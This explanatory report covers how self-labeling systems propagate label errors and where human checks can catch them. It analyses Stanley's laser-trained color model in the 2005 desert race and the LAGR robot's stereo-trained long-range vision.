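# Self-labeling in robots, self-driving cars and language models, and where human oversight can enter

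## What self-labeling is and how label errors spread

Self-labeling means training a machine-learning model on labels that come from a system's own sensors, experience or outputs, without a person labeling each example. A label is the answer that goes with a training example, such as "safe" for a photograph of a gravel path. Some systems instead use a reward, a number that the model is trained to increase. Off-road robots used self-labeling in the mid-2000s, and self-driving cars and language models now learn partly from it. If nobody looks at the individual labels, where can a person still notice that they are wrong?

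A robot with a camera and a motion sensor can label its own photographs. The camera photographs a patch of ground ahead. A few seconds later the wheels roll over that patch, the motion sensor registers no bump, and the software labels the photograph "safe". After an afternoon of driving, the robot has thousands of labeled photographs, and a model trained on them can predict whether ground is safe before the wheels reach it. Real robots have used many signals for this. *Multitask Learning for Scalable and Dense Multilayer Bayesian Map Inference* (2021) lists acceleration, force, torque, vibration and the sound of the robot on the terrain. A talk by Hadsell, Sermanet and colleagues, *Online Learning for Offroad Robots*, adds bumper hits and wheel current.

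The *labeler* is the sensor, rule, model or event that produces the labels, and the *student* is the model that learns from them. Here the labeler is the motion sensor plus a threshold for what counts as a bump, and the student is the camera model. The motion sensor also gives an *independent signal*, meaning evidence about the right answer whose errors do not come from the student. For example, glare can cause errors in the camera model without affecting the bump.

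In an *open loop*, the student's outputs never affect the labels it learns from, as when a person drives the robot and the student only watches. It becomes a *closed loop* once the student helps choose the route, because its outputs or actions then shape its later labels. A *check set* is a small set of human-labeled examples that developers keep out of training and use only to test the student.

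Hadsell (2008) observes in *Learning Long-Range Vision for an Offroad Robot* that a sensor's reliability generally falls as its range grows. Touch is the most reliable, close-range stereo vision somewhat less so, and sight of distant things the least. Many self-labeling robots therefore use a reliable short-range sensor to train a long-range one, which roboticists call near-to-far learning.

### Why people stopped labeling by hand

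Hand labeling is slow and expensive. For *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026), seven student volunteers took about two years to review the labels on 400,000 scanned documents. Robots gather pictures far faster than people can label them. *FLINT* (Bonilla, Boisvert and colleagues, 2026) pooled three human-labeled collections of off-road images to train a terrain model, for a total of 2,952 pictures. For its self-labeled models, it had 104,083 usable frames from 49 recorded drives. Software labeled these frames by projecting the vehicle's path into each one.

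People also often cannot judge *traversability* from an image. The term means whether, and how easily, a particular robot can cross a piece of ground. An annotator looking at a photograph of brush does not know whether the robot can push through it. The robot can find out by driving into the brush, but the result applies only to that robot. As Bonilla and colleagues point out, a robot that can crush brush will label it as traversable, and the label stays the same when a smaller robot learns from it.

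Their field test gives some reason to take the robot's own labels seriously. Four models drove the same route on the same day. The two best self-labeled models needed three operator interventions each over roughly a kilometer. The human-labeled model needed seven, even though it had scored highest on a benchmark of human-annotated images. A model trained with a cruder self-labeling scheme, which marked only the driven strip as safe, needed eight. These small numbers from one route do not establish that machine-made labels are better in general, but they suggest that a model that agrees more closely with human annotators does not necessarily drive a trail better.

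### Random and systematic label errors

Every labeler makes mistakes, and their pattern can matter more than their number. *Random label errors* follow no pattern, so the student (the model trained on the labels) can average them out. *Systematic label errors* recur on the same kind of input, so the student learns to reproduce them.

The mathematics is short. Let η(x) be the true probability that a patch of ground with appearance x is safe. The best possible classifier answers "safe" whenever η(x) is above ½. Now suppose the labeler flips each label with probability f. A "safe" label can arise from a safe patch whose label survived or from an unsafe patch whose label flipped, so the probability of seeing a "safe" label becomes

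η̄(x) = (1 − f) · η(x) + f · (1 − η(x)).

Subtracting ½ from both sides and rearranging gives

η̄(x) − ½ = (1 − 2f) · (η(x) − ½).

If f is below ½, the factor (1 − 2f) is positive, and η̄(x) lies on the same side of ½ as η(x). The best classifier for the noisy labels is then also the best classifier for the true ones. But the noise shrinks the margin, to 80% of its original size when f is 0.1, so the student needs more examples to learn that classifier. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, proved a more general version, in which f can vary between inputs as long as it always stays below ½.

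This guarantee assumes a student flexible enough to represent the best classifier. Menon and colleagues cite a 2008 result by Long and Servedio, who showed that some standard training methods for linear models can produce classifiers little better than guessing, even when labels are flipped uniformly at random. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) derives that deep networks do better in theory, approaching the best classifier under such flips when given enough data. With two classes, this requires a flip rate below one half.

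Where f is above ½, the factor is negative and the best answer reverses. This could plausibly happen to a robot in tall grass, because stereo cameras, which estimate distance by comparing two images, often misread it.

Suppose a robot has collected 10,000 image patches: 5,000 of bare dirt, 4,000 of rocks and tree trunks, and 1,000 of tall grass that it could drive through. One labeler flips 10% of all labels at random. Another gets everything right except tall grass, which it always marks as an obstacle. Each makes about 1,000 mistakes. A simple student model learns the most common label for each kind of terrain.

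| | 10% flipped at random | All tall grass marked as obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels on dirt, rocks and trunks, grass | about 500, 400, 100 | 0, 0, 1,000 |
| Student's answers that match the labels | about 90% | 100% |
| Student's answers that are true | 100% | 90% |
| Student's answers on grass that are true | 100% | 0% |

A developer who looked only at agreement with the labels would prefer the student that is wrong about grass.

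More data makes the student less likely to learn the wrong answer when label errors are random, but more likely to when the labeler is wrong about grass most of the time. With random flips at 10%, a student that sees 11 patches of grass gets mostly wrong labels about 3 times in 10,000, and with 101 patches the chance is negligible. If the bad labeler is less extreme and marks grass as an obstacle 70% of the time, the student learns the wrong answer about 92% of the time with 11 patches and more than 99.99% of the time with 101.

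Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, give a lower bound on this kind of error. They measure how much of the true signal survives in the noisy labels for each input. The measure is zero wherever the most likely noisy label is wrong. If a fraction ε of inputs may have little or no surviving signal, then in the worst case any learner that sees only noisy labels has an expected excess error of at least (1 − 1/K) · ε, where K is the number of classes. The bound also includes a term that shrinks with more data, but this part stays fixed. With two classes and ε at 10%, it is 5%, the excess error a learner would get by guessing at random on the affected inputs, which would require knowing which inputs have unreliable labels.

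Experiments also show that label errors do more harm when they are concentrated than when they are random. In *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN* (2018), Drory, Avidan and colleagues corrupted 20% of the labels in a collection of handwritten digits. When they spread the errors at random, a neural network still reached about 100% accuracy. When they concentrated the errors in groups of similar images, accuracy fell to about 80%. They found that a network's answer tends to follow the most common label among similar training examples. They illustrate concentrated errors with an annotator who sorts cats from dogs and labels every poodle a cat.

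Widely used datasets also contain systematic errors of this sort. RVL-CDIP, the collection that Larson and Leach reviewed, took its documents from an archive of tobacco litigation, and about 10.5% of its labels are wrong. In the "letter" category, 31% are wrong, and when the reviewers could assign a better label, they chose "memo" 84% of the time. The best published model's predictions match 98.8% of the test labels, so they almost certainly reproduce most of the wrong ones.

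Software for finding label errors works poorly here because it usually compares each label with the predictions of a model trained on the same labels. Larson and Leach found that such a model is confident in the erroneous labels, and concluded that only human review could establish the error rate. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026), which deals with data mined from scientific papers, states more generally that once a systematic error has become the majority, no purely statistical detector can separate it from the truth. Separating them requires something from outside the data, such as a physical law or a record of where a value came from.

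Label errors can go unnoticed without a separately labeled check set. In an experiment in *The Achilles Heel of AI* (2025), models appeared to perform well with up to 25% of their labels wrong, because the validation labels contained the same errors. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) similarly argues from theory that learning from noisy labels is impossible without some clean examples or strong assumptions about the noise.

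### How a closed loop can make an error grow

In an open loop, a systematic error stays as large as the labeler made it. A student may even do somewhat better than its labels by averaging out their random errors, as Hadsell found on most of the hand-labeled frames from an off-road robot. In a closed loop, the systematic error can grow in two ways. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) sorts loops by the part of the system that a decision feeds back into, and two of its categories, feedback into the model and feedback into the sampling of the data, are close to these.

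**A model's mistakes can become its labels.** The simplest form of self-labeling uses *pseudo-labels*, which are a model's own predictions treated as correct answers in training. The model learns from a few human-labeled examples, predicts labels for the rest, and then trains on those predictions. Researchers adopted this method because unlabeled data is cheap. But training on a wrong prediction raises the model's confidence in it, which tends to make the error harder to correct. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) describe this problem, which they and others call confirmation bias, in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*.

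They measured the effect on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. With 4,000 human labels, plain pseudo-labeling gave an error of 11.4%. Blending pairs of images and their labels during training, which lowers the model's confidence, reduced the error to 7.2%. With only 500 human labels, the error with blending was 32.1%. Training batches of 100 images averaged about one human label each, so the researchers set a minimum number of human-labeled images per batch, which reduced the bias. Keeping only the model's most confident predictions is less dependable. *CoVar* (2026) finds that high-confidence pseudo-labels can be wrong, and that training reinforces the wrong ones that pass this filter.

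An independent signal can break this cycle. In *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, Blum and Mitchell (1998) classified web pages with two learners that labeled examples for each other, one using the words on a page and the other using the words in links to it. They proved that if these two sources are independent among pages of the same true class, and the task is learnable under random label errors, even a weak initial classifier can reach arbitrarily high accuracy without further human labels. Independence makes one learner's mistakes random rather than systematic relative to the other's input, so they average out. This condition is very strong, and Blum and Mitchell doubted that real web pages satisfy it.

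A training signal that seems independent of a model can still carry the model's errors. Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026), in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, trained a small language model to misread "at most n" as "fewer than n". The model then wrote programming tasks, ran its own programs to produce the answer key, and trained on those of its solutions that matched the key. Because it had written the misreading into the programs, running them was not an independent test. In the first round of one run, the key contained the error on all 431 tasks that the researchers could check. After three rounds, the model gave the right answer on at most 3% of attempts at test items that exposed the error. The figure was between 23% and 58% when the key came from programs written by a copy of the model without the planted error. Developers will not usually have a teacher like that copy, known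 to be free of the mistake.

**The student's choices determine what data it collects.** The robot that has learned to treat tall grass as an obstacle steers around it, so the motion sensor never records a smooth crossing. Even a perfectly accurate sensor cannot correct an error about ground that the robot never touches. If the software also counts undriven ground as unsafe, each detour produces another false label. In their best-performing labeling scheme, Bonilla and colleagues guarded against this by leaving most undriven surfaces unlabeled, reasoning that driving around a patch of grass once is no evidence that grass is impassable.

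Gaps in a robot's driving data can also make it overestimate where it can drive. *ScaTE* (2022) notes that this data covers only ground the robot managed to cross, so a model may rate unfamiliar bumps or bushes as highly traversable and the robot may drive into them.

The experiment by Chauhan and colleagues had both a filter and a blind spot of this kind. Their loop trained only on tasks that the model solved between one and seven times out of eight. A second planted error, counting "the k-th smallest" from zero, appeared on nearly every attempt. Correct answers were therefore too rare for many useful tasks to pass the filter, and in one six-round run a mostly correct answer key barely changed how often the error appeared. The blind spot was lists that do not contain the limit n, which the model almost never wrote (4 of 10,924 tasks). As training corrected the "at most" error, the model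 began to overcount on those lists, in 18% to 38% of attempts by the third round. The experiment does not prove that the gap caused the new error, but a test made up only of cases where the old error showed would have missed the new one.

Neither route always makes errors grow out of control. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) repeatedly trained language models on their own outputs and found that in most settings a planted trait did not grow. When it did grow under ordinary fine-tuning, changing the random seed generally removed the effect, and the models tended to lapse into obviously repetitive text. The exception was continual preference training, which keeps updating the same model on judgments of which answer is better and could make a model more biased while it still appeared to work. Unnoticed errors therefore seem more likely to persist without growing, but those that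 do grow seem more dangerous.

### Four questions for any self-labeling system

The same four questions apply to a desert racer and to a language model that grades its own answers. The robot from the opening example illustrates each question.

1. **Who or what makes the label?** A motion sensor and a threshold, so the likely errors are those of the sensor and of whoever set the threshold.
2. **Can the student influence it?** The camera model cannot change what the sensor registers on a given patch. If it helps to steer, it does change which patches the sensor ever meets.
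3. **What did people decide in advance?** Someone chose how hard a jolt counts as a bump, how fast the robot drives while collecting data, and what label, if any, undriven ground receives.
4. **What check could reveal an error?** Human-labeled photographs kept out of training would help, provided that they include tall grass and that the annotators know what this robot can cross. Driving the robot into the grass under supervision would be a more direct test.

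## A laser teaching a camera: Stanley in the 2005 desert race

Stanley was a driverless Volkswagen Touareg built by a team led by Stanford University. It won the 2005 Grand Challenge, a 132-mile race in the Mojave Desert held by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. In the first race, a year earlier, no robot had covered more than 5% of the course. As Stanley drove, its lasers labeled the ground close to the car, and a color model trained on those labels was used to find road farther ahead, a method called near-to-far learning. *Self-supervised Monocular Road Detection in Desert Terrain* (Dahlkamp, Kaehler and colleagues, 2006) describes this road finder. A longer paper, *Stanley* (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2006), describes the rest of the car's software.

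The lasers could detect obstacles up to about 22 m away, which was enough for driving at 25 mph, but the team estimated that the car would need to reach 35 mph. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so it roughly doubles between those two speeds. The camera could often pick out road 70 m ahead, but desert road looks much like the desert around it, and the road's appearance changes with the surface, the light and the dust on the lens. The team therefore wanted a model that kept relearning what the road looked like.

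### How the lasers labeled the ground

Five lasers on the roof scanned the ground ahead, and software sorted the readings into a grid. The software marked a cell as an obstacle if two nearby laser points differed in height by more than a threshold. It marked cells with readings but no such pair as drivable, and cells without readings as unknown.

In its simplest form, this rule made systematic errors. If the software misjudges the car's tilt by half a degree, the measured height of a point 30 m away shifts by about 26 cm. That is well over the 15 cm threshold, so the rule can mark flat road as an obstacle. On the team's reference data, it marked 12.6% of known drivable ground as obstacles. Because the tilt estimate drifts, the false height differences grew with the time between two readings. The team switched to a statistical test that gives a height difference less weight the further apart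 in time the readings are.

Stanley's labeler owed much of its accuracy to human driving, which the team used to tune this test. A person drove only over clear ground, and software labeled the driven strip "drivable" and a strip on either side "obstacle". Many of the side labels were wrong, since most desert beside a road is flat. Even so, tuning cut the rate of false obstacles on driven ground to 0.002% on separate test data and barely changed the share of the side strips marked as obstacle. The wrong labels probably did little harm because the tuning adjusted only a few thresholds and noise settings, which left little room to learn a false pattern.

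### How the color model learned

For each camera image, the software chose a four-sided patch of the laser map, typically 10 to 20 m ahead, in which every cell was drivable. It projected the patch into the image and took the pixels inside as examples of drivable ground. It then grouped these pixels by their red, green and blue values into a few clusters and summarized each cluster as a Gaussian, a three-dimensional bell curve. Each Gaussian has a mean color μ, a covariance Σ for the spread of colors around it, and a pixel count m.

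The software also kept a memory of Gaussians from earlier images. It compared each new Gaussian j with every stored Gaussian i:

d(i, j) = (μᵢ − μⱼ)ᵀ (Σᵢ + Σⱼ)⁻¹ (μᵢ − μⱼ).

This is a squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures a difference in color relative to the usual spread of colors. A brightness difference of 20 means little on a road whose brightness varies by 30, and a lot on one where it varies by 5. If the closest stored Gaussian lay within a set threshold, the software merged the two, weighting each by its pixel count:

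μᵢ ← (mᵢμᵢ + mⱼμⱼ) / (mᵢ + mⱼ)

Σᵢ ← (mᵢΣᵢ + mⱼΣⱼ) / (mᵢ + mⱼ)

mᵢ ← mᵢ + mⱼ.

If no stored Gaussian was close enough, the new one took a free slot in memory or replaced the stored one with the smallest count. The model could adapt to gradual changes in light by merging Gaussians, and to a new surface immediately by replacing one.

After each update, the software multiplied every count by a factor γ below 1, so that older colors counted for less. If every image adds p pixels to the same Gaussian, its count settles at γp/(1 − γ), and each new image contributes a fraction 1 − γ of the mean. If γ were 0.9, that fraction would be 10%.

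To find distant road, the software removed the sky and measured how far each remaining pixel's color x lay from the stored Gaussians:

(x − μᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (x − μᵢ).

Stanley classified a pixel as drivable if its color was close to at least one Gaussian and it belonged to a region connected to the laser patch. The second condition excluded unconnected areas, such as a hillside, that were the same color as the road.

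This method needs no examples of undrivable ground. Davies and Lienhart developed an alternative with the Stanford team, described in *Using CART to Segment Road Images* (2005), that trained a decision tree on both road and non-road pixels. It took its first non-road examples from around the horizon, then used its own predictions from the previous image as pseudo-labels. To guard against mistakes, the software checked the tree's output against the laser patch and the presumed non-road area. If too many pixels in either were misclassified, it returned a blank image, and after several blanks in a row, the car had to slow down.

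On test data from the 2004 course, the tree detected 87% of the road beyond 50 m on flat desert, compared with 69% for the Gaussians. In the mountains, the Gaussians detected more of the road at every distance but produced more false alarms. The team chose the Gaussians because undrivable examples are hard to find on an open lakebed. Dahlkamp and colleagues report that they raced with the simplest version of the color model because its behavior was more predictable.

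Davies and Lienhart also made a set of 1,000 hand-labeled images to check the laser's labels directly. About 8.5% of the pixels in the laser patch were not road. The errors were partly systematic, since the laser often included flat, rough ground beside the road and even small plants. Some of this ground may have been drivable, so the figure probably overstates how often the laser was wrong about safety. The label errors carried through to the decision tree, whose output wrongly marked an average of 3,077 pixels per image as road. Of these, 1,785 came from the laser patch.

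Newer systems perceive things farther away, using other sources of labels. *Self-Supervised Sparse Sensor Fusion for Long Range Perception* (2025) describes a model for trucks that is pretrained to predict raw sensor data and detects objects up to 250 m away. For off-road robots, *Distilling Global Traversability Priors for Image-based Affordance Prediction in Off-road Environments* (2026) takes labels for distant ground from a satellite map aligned with the robot's own experience.

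### Limiting what the camera could change

Stanley's software planned every path in the laser map alone, and the camera could only raise the speed cap from 25 to 35 mph. If the color model found no drivable corridor out to 40 m, the car slowed to 25 mph, a speed at which the lasers' range was sufficient without the camera. Thrun and colleagues explain that color varies naturally even on flat ground, so a change of color is a poor reason to swerve.

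An episode at the qualifying event shows why this mattered. Stanley drove from pavement onto grass, both of which were drivable. While the laser patch lay on pavement, the color model classified the grass ahead as undrivable. Less than a second after the patch reached the grass, the model classified the grass as drivable and still marked the hay bales as obstacles. A car that steered by the color model might have kept off the grass and never corrected the mistake, like the grass-avoiding robot in the previous section. Stanley's camera affected only its speed, so the color model's output did not determine which ground the lasers scanned and labeled next.

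*Adaptive Road Following using Self-Supervised Learning and Reverse Optical Flow* (Lieb, Lookingbill and Thrun, 2005) describes another road follower from the same laboratory. Its software assumed that the car was already on the road and learned the road's appearance from that. If a car steering this way drifted onto the verge, the software would start to learn the verge as road. It had no protection against this error, whereas Stanley's lasers measured the shape of the ground, and those measurements could show that the color model was wrong.

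The speed rule protected Stanley well when the model rejected good road, although the car lost time. It protected the car less well when the model accepted an obstacle as road, because Stanley could then approach at 35 mph and have only the lasers' 22 m, or about 1.4 seconds, in which to react. At 25 mph it would have had 2 seconds. Dahlkamp and colleagues acknowledge that the model could not detect brown objects on a brown road, where this error is likely.

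Engineers now use the term runtime assurance for designs in which a simple, verifiable component limits a complex one. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as constraining the learned controller's "operational authority" rather than verifying the controller. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) presents a version for cars. Learned software drives the car, and a conventional laser-based detector checks the software. The detector is guaranteed to find any obstacle at distance x that is at least kx + b tall, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. The designers use this guarantee to derive a maximum speed at which the car can always avoid hitting such an obstacle. If the learned software proposes an unsafe action, it can replan once within the stated limits before the safety layer overrides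 it.

This gives learned software far more control than Stanley's color model had, but the guarantee holds only up to the speed the laser supports. Stanley used its camera to drive faster than that, so under a similar rule it would probably have had to stay near 25 mph.

### What the camera was worth in the race

Stanley finished in 6 hours, 53 minutes and 58 seconds. The runner-up, Carnegie Mellon University's Sandstorm, took 7:04:50. After the race, the Stanford team used the logs to simulate the same drive without the camera. In the simulation, the car was limited to 25 mph throughout and finished in just over 7:05.

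Dahlkamp and colleagues conclude that Stanley could not have won without the color model. Thrun and colleagues say only that it would "possibly" have finished behind Sandstorm. The more cautious wording seems right, because the simulated car without the color model loses by well under a minute in a seven-hour race, and a small error in the simulation could reverse the order. The estimate that the color model saved about 11 minutes is better supported than the claim about who would have won.

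That saving is less than 3% of the finishing time, because the camera often made no difference to the speed. Over 68.2% of the course, Stanley drove at speeds calculated beforehand from DARPA's limits and the sharpness of the turns. Rough or steep ground slowed it over another 18.1%, and the color model held it to 25 mph over 13.1%. The model did give useful warning when Stanley caught up with H1ghlander, a Carnegie Mellon robot, by detecting it from 40 m away, about twice the range of the lasers.

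The most visible errors of the race came from the lasers. Their data stream stalled 17 times, mostly between miles 22 and 35, for between 0.3 and 1.1 seconds. The stalls gave readings the wrong timestamps, which created phantom obstacles in the map. Stanley swerved sharply four times, once onto a bank of earth beside the road that happened to be drivable. Keeping the camera from controlling the steering could not prevent these swerves, because the fault was in the lasers, which the team trusted to steer.

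Stanley's software also could not tell tall grass from rocks, according to Thrun and colleagues. The lasers measured height, and both stand above the ground. A color model that learned from the lasers would have had no examples of tall grass labeled as drivable, and more driving would not have fixed this.

### What people decided and checked

The color model learned on its own during the race, but people had chosen its settings beforehand. Dahlkamp and colleagues tuned them by comparing the model's output with the route corridor that DARPA supplied, a list of coordinates and widths marking the course. People had defined the corridor without using Stanley's lasers, so the comparison could expose errors that the laser and the color model shared. But the corridor was only approximate. Thrun and colleagues show a mountain pass where an earth bank reached well into it, and a robot that followed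 the coordinates blindly would probably have failed there.

The team also tested the whole car with a safety driver, who could take over at any time. They mainly measured the average distance between failures that forced the driver to intervene. It rose from about 1 mile in December 2004 to 20 miles in July 2005, and there were no such failures in the last 418 miles before the qualifying event. The team then stopped changing the software. Testing did not remove every problem. Dahlkamp and colleagues report that Stanley sideswiped one of 181 test obstacles. During the race the team could not intervene, although a DARPA vehicle followed with a remote stop switch.

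### Shocks as labels for rough ground

Rough ground can damage a fast car even without obstacles. During the race, Stanley measured jolts with an accelerometer and slowed down after a hard one. Stavens, Hoffmann and Thrun fitted the speed controller to human driving, and report in *Online Speed Adaptation using Supervised Learning for High-Speed, Off-Road Autonomous Driving* that it set the car's speed for nearly 20% of the race. Its weakness was that it slowed the car only after the car hit the first rut.

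Stavens and Thrun (2006), in *A Self-Supervised Terrain Roughness Estimator for Off-Road Autonomous Driving*, built a replacement after the race, using the recorded data. Accelerometer readings provided the labels to train a model that took laser points as input. The model learned to predict the jolt before the wheels reached the spot.

A raw jolt makes a poor label because it depends on speed as well as on the ground. Stanley's controller made this worse by slowing the car once the ground became rough, so later ruts would have produced weaker jolts and looked smoother than they were. Stavens and Thrun found that the jolt from a given bump rises almost linearly with speed in the range that mattered, so they divided the jolt by the speed. A rut that produces 0.6 g at 30 mph and 0.3 g at 15 mph gets the same label both times, 0.02 g per mph. They also filtered out slow vibrations, which came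 from gravity and the suspension.

The student compared pairs of nearby laser points. A large height difference raised the roughness score. The score fell if the two readings were far apart in time or space, or if the car was pitching or rolling quickly, since the height difference was then more likely to be a measurement error. Training set the weight of each term by maximizing

T − λF,

where T is the share of rough patches that the model detected and F is the share of smooth patches that it wrongly flagged. People chose λ = 5, which penalized false alarms heavily, and set the cutoff for "rough" at 0.02 g per mph.

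Stavens and Thrun trained the model on miles 60 to 70 of the race and tested it on miles 70 to 80. It identified rough ground better than methods adapted from obstacle detection, often by as much as 50%, and they found that it would have reduced shocks considerably for a small loss of speed. But only 42 of the 11,470 jolts recorded in the training data and 58 of the 13,325 in the test data counted as rough patches, so these results rest on few examples. Every laser point also lay within 30 cm of where the rear tires had passed, so the experiment did not test the model on ground that Stanley had avoided.

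## Stereo vision teaching long-range vision on DARPA's LAGR robot

Learning Applied to Ground Robots (LAGR), a program DARPA created in 2004, required a robot about a meter long to cross woods, scrub and parkland at walking speed. Stanley had a list of coordinates to follow along a desert road, but the LAGR robot was given only the GPS position of a goal up to 200 m away, usually out of sight. It had no lasers, and its stereo cameras gave useful distances only to about 12 m. Scientific American reports that Larry Jackel, the program's founder, compared this kind of short sight to driving in dense fog. With such limited range, a robot could drive deep into a dead end that a person would have noticed from the start.

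A team from New York University (NYU) and the company Net-Scale Technologies addressed this with near-to-far learning, using stereo instead of Stanley's lasers. Stereo software labeled the ground nearby, and a camera model trained on those labels classified the rest of the image. Hadsell gives the fullest account in her 2008 thesis. Hadsell, Ben and colleagues (2009) reported in *Learning long‐range vision for autonomous off‐road driving* that the trained model's range was 5 m to more than 100 m.

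The student had more influence on the LAGR robot, where it helped choose the route, than on Stanley, where it could change only the car's speed. Its output never entered the stereo labels, but it affected which ground the robot got close enough to label with stereo.

Jackel, Hackett and colleagues (2007) write in *How DARPA Structures Its Robotics Programs to Improve Locomotion and Navigation* that earlier off-road robots followed fixed rules and kept making the same errors. For LAGR, DARPA gave every team identical robots. Each month the teams sent in their code, and government staff ran it three times on a course the teams had not seen. The software could keep its map from one run to the next. A baseline navigation program from Carnegie Mellon University drove the same courses to show how hard they were. At the end of the first phase, all eight teams' software drove at 1.2 to 2.2 times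 the baseline's speed.

### How the stereo labeler worked

Stereo software matches points between two camera images and calculates each point's distance from how far it shifts between them, producing a three-dimensional cloud of points. To find the ground in this cloud, Hadsell's labeler took a random sample of points, counted how many lay on each candidate plane, and refined the plane with the most. It considered only slopes that the robot could reasonably drive, so that it would not pick a wall or a table top.

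One plane is rarely enough outdoors. If the software fits a plane to a street, the sidewalk sticks up above it, and a hill behind a lawn looks like an obstacle. The labeler therefore removed the points close to the first plane and fitted another to the rest, up to three in all. With a plane written as ax + by + cz + d = 0, and (a, b, c) scaled to length 1, the distance of a point from it is

D = |ax + by + cz + d|.

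Points within a set distance of any of the planes counted as ground.

A filter then looked for false obstacles among the remaining points. It divided the image into blocks of 10 by 10 pixels and computed the mean μ and variance ν of the points' distances from the nearest plane. A block counted as ground if

(μ < low mean limit and ν < high variance limit) or (μ < high mean limit and ν < low variance limit).

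Flat ground with grass or leaves poking up passes the first condition. If eight of ten points lie on the plane and two lie on blades 30 cm above it, the mean distance from the plane is only 6 cm, though the points are scattered. A smooth hillside passes the other condition, because all ten points might lie about 40 cm from the nearest plane with almost no spread. A bush with points spread evenly from the ground to 1.2 m has a mean distance of 60 cm. Hadsell, Erkan and colleagues give an upper limit of 50 cm for a similar version in *Deep Belief Net Learning in a Long-Range Vision System*, and the bush would fail both conditions under that limit.

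Next, the software projected the obstacle points onto the nearest ground plane. Many of the points from a tree trunk landed on the same spot, which the labeler marked as the trunk's foot. It marked no foot where grass changed gradually to scrub and then trees, because the points there did not pile up in this way. Feet were useful because they lie at ground level, so the software could use their position in the image to estimate how far away they were.

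Finally, the labeler computed weighted averages of the ground points (G), foot points (F) and obstacle points (O) in each small window of the image, with the most weight at the center.

| Label | Rule | What the window shows |
|---|---|---|
| Super-ground | G > 0.8, O < 0.1, F < 0.01 | Almost nothing but ground |
| Ground | G > 0.4, F < 0.1 | Some ground, with less certainty |
| Footline | F > 0.6, G > 0.1 | The foot of an obstacle, near the center |
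| Obstacle | O > 0.4, F < 0.1 | Some obstacle, with less certainty |
| Super-obstacle | O > 0.8, G < 0.1, F < 0.01 | Almost nothing but obstacle |

Five labels kept doubtful windows, such as one containing half a tree trunk and half a lawn, separate from clear ones. Two labels would have forced them into one class or the other. For the two less certain labels, the training target was the value of G or O instead of 1.

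### Why label errors were dangerous

Hadsell writes that false obstacles from hills and tufts of grass could be "disastrous" for the classifier, which retrained about twice a second on the latest stereo labels. If stereo marked a grassy slope beside the robot as an obstacle, the classifier could learn to classify grass as an obstacle all the way to the horizon. The robot might then plan a long detour around an open field.

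Stereo can also fail on repeating patterns such as fence posts, tall grass and dry brush, where the software may match a post in one image with its neighbor in the other and get the distance wrong. Sun glare can create false matches, and smooth surfaces may give no match. The filter removed some of the resulting false obstacles, but it could not supply labels where stereo had no data. Hadsell warns that if the stereo labels are very bad or missing, the learning "will eventually falter".

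The filter also relied on a human guess that tall grass is drivable. It used the same limits on height and spread everywhere, although soft grass and stiff scrub of the same shape can differ in whether they stop a robot. Hadsell says the filter's first condition may indicate tall grass, but one of her test courses contained tall grass that the robot could not cross.

### How the student learned to see farther

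A tree 60 m away looks much smaller than the same tree at 6 m, so a student trained on nearby trees might not recognize it. The software cut the image into seven bands by estimated distance and rescaled them, so that similar objects had about the same height in every band. A neural network, trained beforehand on recorded drives, turned each window of 25 by 12 pixels into a list of 100 numbers, x. For each label i, a simple classifier then computed a probability:

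qᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^−(wᵢ·x + bᵢ)).

As the robot drove, the software adjusted the weights wᵢ to bring this probability closer to the stereo target pᵢ:

wᵢ ← wᵢ + η(pᵢ − qᵢ)x,

where η sets the size of the step. It trained on up to 1,000 recent examples of each label, so that a robot crossing an open lawn did not immediately forget what a tree looked like. It also pulled the weights toward default values learned from many kinds of terrain, which probably limited the damage from a short run of bad labels.

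This method assumes that the kinds of obstacle in the distance are usually also present closer to the robot, according to a Tech Briefs description of similar software. Where that is false, the student's labels are guesses. Hadsell notes that the student could mislabel a distant area unlike anything nearby, then label it correctly once the robot came closer. If the wrong label made the robot steer away, that correction might never happen.

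### Checking the student against a person

The NYU team at first measured the student against its own stereo labels. Hadsell and colleagues reported that, in an earlier version, the student and the labels disagreed 15.14% of the time with learning on, and 32.06% with default weights and learning off. This showed that the student was learning from stereo, but the measure would have counted any correction of a stereo mistake as an error.

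For her thesis, Hadsell built a check set of 160 frames from 25 recorded drives. A person drew a line along the base of each obstacle and along other dangerous edges, and every pixel from the bottom of the image up to the first line counted as drivable. The software reduced the student model's five labels to drivable or not, then compared them with the person's labels.

The average error was 7.86% with the best features and 19.37% with the weakest, which described each window by its similarity to 100 typical patches. Learning during the drive reduced the error. When Hadsell froze the classifier at its default weights, the error was 12.64%, even with one of the two best sets of features.

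The best features came from a network that first learned to give similar outputs for two views of the same place and was then tuned briefly on stereo labels. The software paired the views using the places' estimated positions. A network trained from scratch on stereo labels did worse, at 12.36%. Hadsell suggests that the check set covered a wider range of scenes than the network had learned to handle. Hadsell and colleagues found that training from scratch on stereo labels also produced noisy features, which made learning during the drive unpredictable. Errors in the stereo labels may have contributed, but the comparison did not isolate their effect.

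### Why the student could beat its labeler

Hadsell ran the stereo labeler on the same 160 frames. It was less accurate overall than the student that had learned from it, and it had the higher error on most of the frames. The stereo labels were evidently somewhat inaccurate, although *Learning Long-Range Perception Using Self-Supervision from Short-Range Sensors and Odometry* (2018) defines self-supervision in robotics as a robot acquiring "ground truth labels" by itself.

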